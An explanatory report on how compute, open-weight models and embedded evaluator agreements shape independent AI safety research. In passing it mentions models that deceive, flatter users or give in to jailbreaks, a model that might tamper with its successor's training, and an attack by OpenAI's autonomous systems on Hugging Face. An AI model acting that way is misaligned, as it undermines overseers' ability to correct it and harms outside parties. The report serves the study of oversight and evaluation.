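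Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early run, which Import AI (2026) covered in April. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's potential − weak model's performance)

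Two Anthropic researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five more. If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if trained on correct labels, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% right. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours, and model training and API use cost about $18,000. On new data, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding.

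In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied GPUs and citations.) The test covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and posted its score for the others.

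The score for each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which is low for a method that helps on only one benchmark. With fractions of 0.50 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.26, but the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.02) = 0.10.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The study's checks were also too coarse to rule out side effects from the agents' methods. Scores on an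 instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, though each drop was within the margin of error.

The costs are low enough for many universities. At $4 an hour in API fees, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about 19 hours on four H200s, plus time for evaluation. Few academics have chips that new, but most of the benchmarks and all the target models in the main experiment are public. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley co-authored one of the benchmarks, Tensor Trust, so the company's agents relied partly on academic work.

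Universities could not have run another experiment in the study because they had no access to the model it used, an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in that model at once, testing more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples and reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

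Compute may matter more as safety problems get harder. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test would be long and expensive. A lab that can run hundreds of these tests at once would have a large advantage over one that can run two.

More money and computing power also can't yet supply good judgement about what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so most models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

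Claude Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. One reader of the *TASTE* post objected in a comment that both people and models had too little time, with people getting about ten minutes per proposal. *rTaste* (2026), a later study of AI research in general, also found that agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them.

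Judgement matters most for questions that no benchmark can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves such questions, and that AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People who can find these errors would be valuable, and a university can employ them without a large cluster. But they would need access to the work, which a company may keep private.

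### Competition for compute inside companies

Safety teams inside companies can't use most of their employers' chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that starts by giving 50% of its compute to research to make models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements of any company.

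Suppose the company doubles the safety share to 10%. If the extra compute comes from customers, they lose 11% of their compute. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, but by a smaller percentage than the cut. In the model, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so cutting capability research from 50% to 45% of the total multiplies the speed by √0.9, or about 0.95. An 18-month development period would then take about a month longer.

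Which source harms customers less depends partly on how much compute already goes to research. Under Gan's other assumptions, taking compute from capability research harms them less when that research's share exceeds 64%. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure doesn't separate capability research from safety research. By this reasoning, the lab could fund more safety work with relatively little harm to its customers, if it were willing to slow down.

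Competition for chips may also affect outsiders' access to models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. But in a separate tally of the 20 with a clear view on release, only ten expected internal use, while four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth.

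In ten of the interviews, researchers mentioned limited compute as a reason to keep such models internal, since chips that serve the public can't also speed up a company's own research. If they are right, outsiders could lose access to the best models no matter how many GPUs universities buy.

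## Can public compute, open models and access to labs keep safety research independent?

Public compute and open-weight models can keep a good deal of safety research independent, because researchers can use them without a company's continuing consent. But outsiders need a developer's permission to study its best models. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in late 2026 let outsiders see much more than before, while giving the company a say in what those outsiders publish.

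### Public compute

Public compute addresses the shortage of chips by giving researchers time on large shared computers that a government pays for. The main new American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). According to Allen and Taufer, its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is now working out how a permanent resource will run. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but the award that funds it ends in 2027.

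The universities that already do the most research also use these shared machines the most. Between 2014 and 2023, people at "R1" universities, the most research-intensive category in the American classification, made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the NAIRR pilot, and NAIRR may spread its time more widely. But winning public money also takes staff. Allen and Taufer point to a Department of Energy programme for AI in science whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened, which favours universities that employ people to write proposals.

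The UK's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. In 2025 the government pledged over £1 billion to expand it, aiming to make it twenty times as large by 2030. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes the first evaluation, which the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and the machines had enough capacity to meet demand. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, but the survey left out people who were turned down or never applied.

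The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was starting to limit demand, partly because a government venture fund now gives start-ups time on the machines. The strain on capacity is greater in Australia. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) describes public machines so overstretched that academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

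Neither the American nor the British programme is large enough to close the gap with companies. NSF's $35 million is 0.7% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, although the award is for an operations centre and so understates the value of the machines. Compute for the leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, a rate that would match the twentyfold British expansion in less than two years. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

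Salmon reports that a second consultancy, Technopolis, puts current British demand for compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. Either the estimate or the reporting of it is probably wrong, because even the lower figure would require 3.8 million H100s running constantly, two and a half times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre in the world.

Size matters less for safety research than for building models. A more practical concern is whether safety researchers get any time on the machines. Neither Allen and Taufer nor Salmon gives a figure for the share of that time that goes to safety work. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public programmes favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability and the safety and security of large models. Without such a priority, a safety team competes with everyone else who wants GPUs, and Technopolis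 found that references to AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years.

Public money can also fund models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention Chinese government-sponsored labs, which give researchers enough compute to train large models. They also mention BigScience, a collaboration that built the open language model BLOOM with help from a French public computing organisation. But most open models that researchers study come from companies.

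### Open-weight models

Researchers who download an open-weight model don't have to pay to train their own. They can also test what caused an answer in a way that an ordinary API doesn't allow, by recording the values inside the model as it produces the answer, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes.

Running a large model still takes many GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory just to hold them at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, but the typical academic has four GPUs. Northeastern University used NSF money to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric to deal with this problem. It loads large open models onto shared computers, and researchers send in code that reads or alters a model's internal values.

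The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

That figure may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident.

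A lag of a few months does little harm to most research on how language models work. The harder problem is that open and closed models with the same scores can differ in their training data, alignment training and safeguards. Suppose a researcher finds that an internal signal makes an open model flatter its users. The experiment shows that flattery can arise this way, and finding the same signal in several unrelated open models would make it more likely that closed models have it too. The researcher could then test through an API whether a closed model flatters users in the same situations. Even if it does, the cause may be different, and only someone with access to the closed model's internals can check.

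Researchers cannot answer some other questions by studying open models, however good those models become. These include how often a company's product misleads its users and whether the company's monitoring catches a model that misbehaves during training.

Open weights offer unusual independence because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from publishing what they find in it. But the supply of new open models depends on business decisions. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons companies release them, including getting outsiders to test and improve them for free, making recruits familiar with the company's tools and selling related products. A company can stop releasing open models when those reasons no longer apply.

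### From structured access to embedded assessors

For models that companies keep private, Besiroglu and colleagues proposed structured access and third-party auditing. Under structured access, the developer lets researchers work with a model but limits how they can use, modify or reproduce it. OpenAI and Meta had such programmes for their large language models GPT-3 and OPT-175B, respectively, for academics and people in government and civil society. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks the developer's claims about a system's safety, security, privacy or fairness. Structured access can let researchers choose their own questions, whereas an audit starts from the developer's claims.

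Besiroglu and colleagues left much of the design open, including who would pay for audits and how to stop access from going only to well-connected institutions. They suggested that NAIRR could set a standard protocol. In one respect, Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further than either proposal by bringing outsiders into their offices, but each has negotiated its own terms.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and it could have done harm there, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Apollo's example is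 an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before the final version, so a test of that version could not have caught it.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

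The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) add details.

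| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests |
| Who publishes | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research | Transluce |
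| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information and any result about internal-only models |
| What the assessor can say about it | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

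OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

In a separate assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

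OpenAI's terms fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

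### What outsiders gain, and what they depend on

METR's work at Anthropic has produced findings that no outsider could have reached with an API or a public supercomputer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

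Readers can do little to check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a greater loss, since a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

A House of Commons committee has so far failed to get the full report. On 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private. This seems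 right, at least if the committee can keep the report secure. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is similar in that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any powers it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges was writing in September, before METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. That disagreement is some evidence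 that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but Anthropic still controls METR's access.

Money also makes evaluators dependent on labs, though the new arrangements limit this. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute. An embedded assessor therefore relies on the company it assesses for both compute and model access, and could lose both at once.

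University researchers don't appear to get comparable access. None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university. The other organisations Anthropic names aren't universities either: the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and, in early discussions, Hugging Face. The format is also an obstacle, because few professors can leave their teaching to spend months in a company's offices, and the company may have to approve each person. Academics could join an assessor's team, but they would then work under its agreement with the company. Most university groups will have to rely on open models, ordinary APIs and whatever the assessors can publish.

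Government bodies aren't guaranteed access either. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together previously. The institute had enough expertise, and more chips would not have gained it access.
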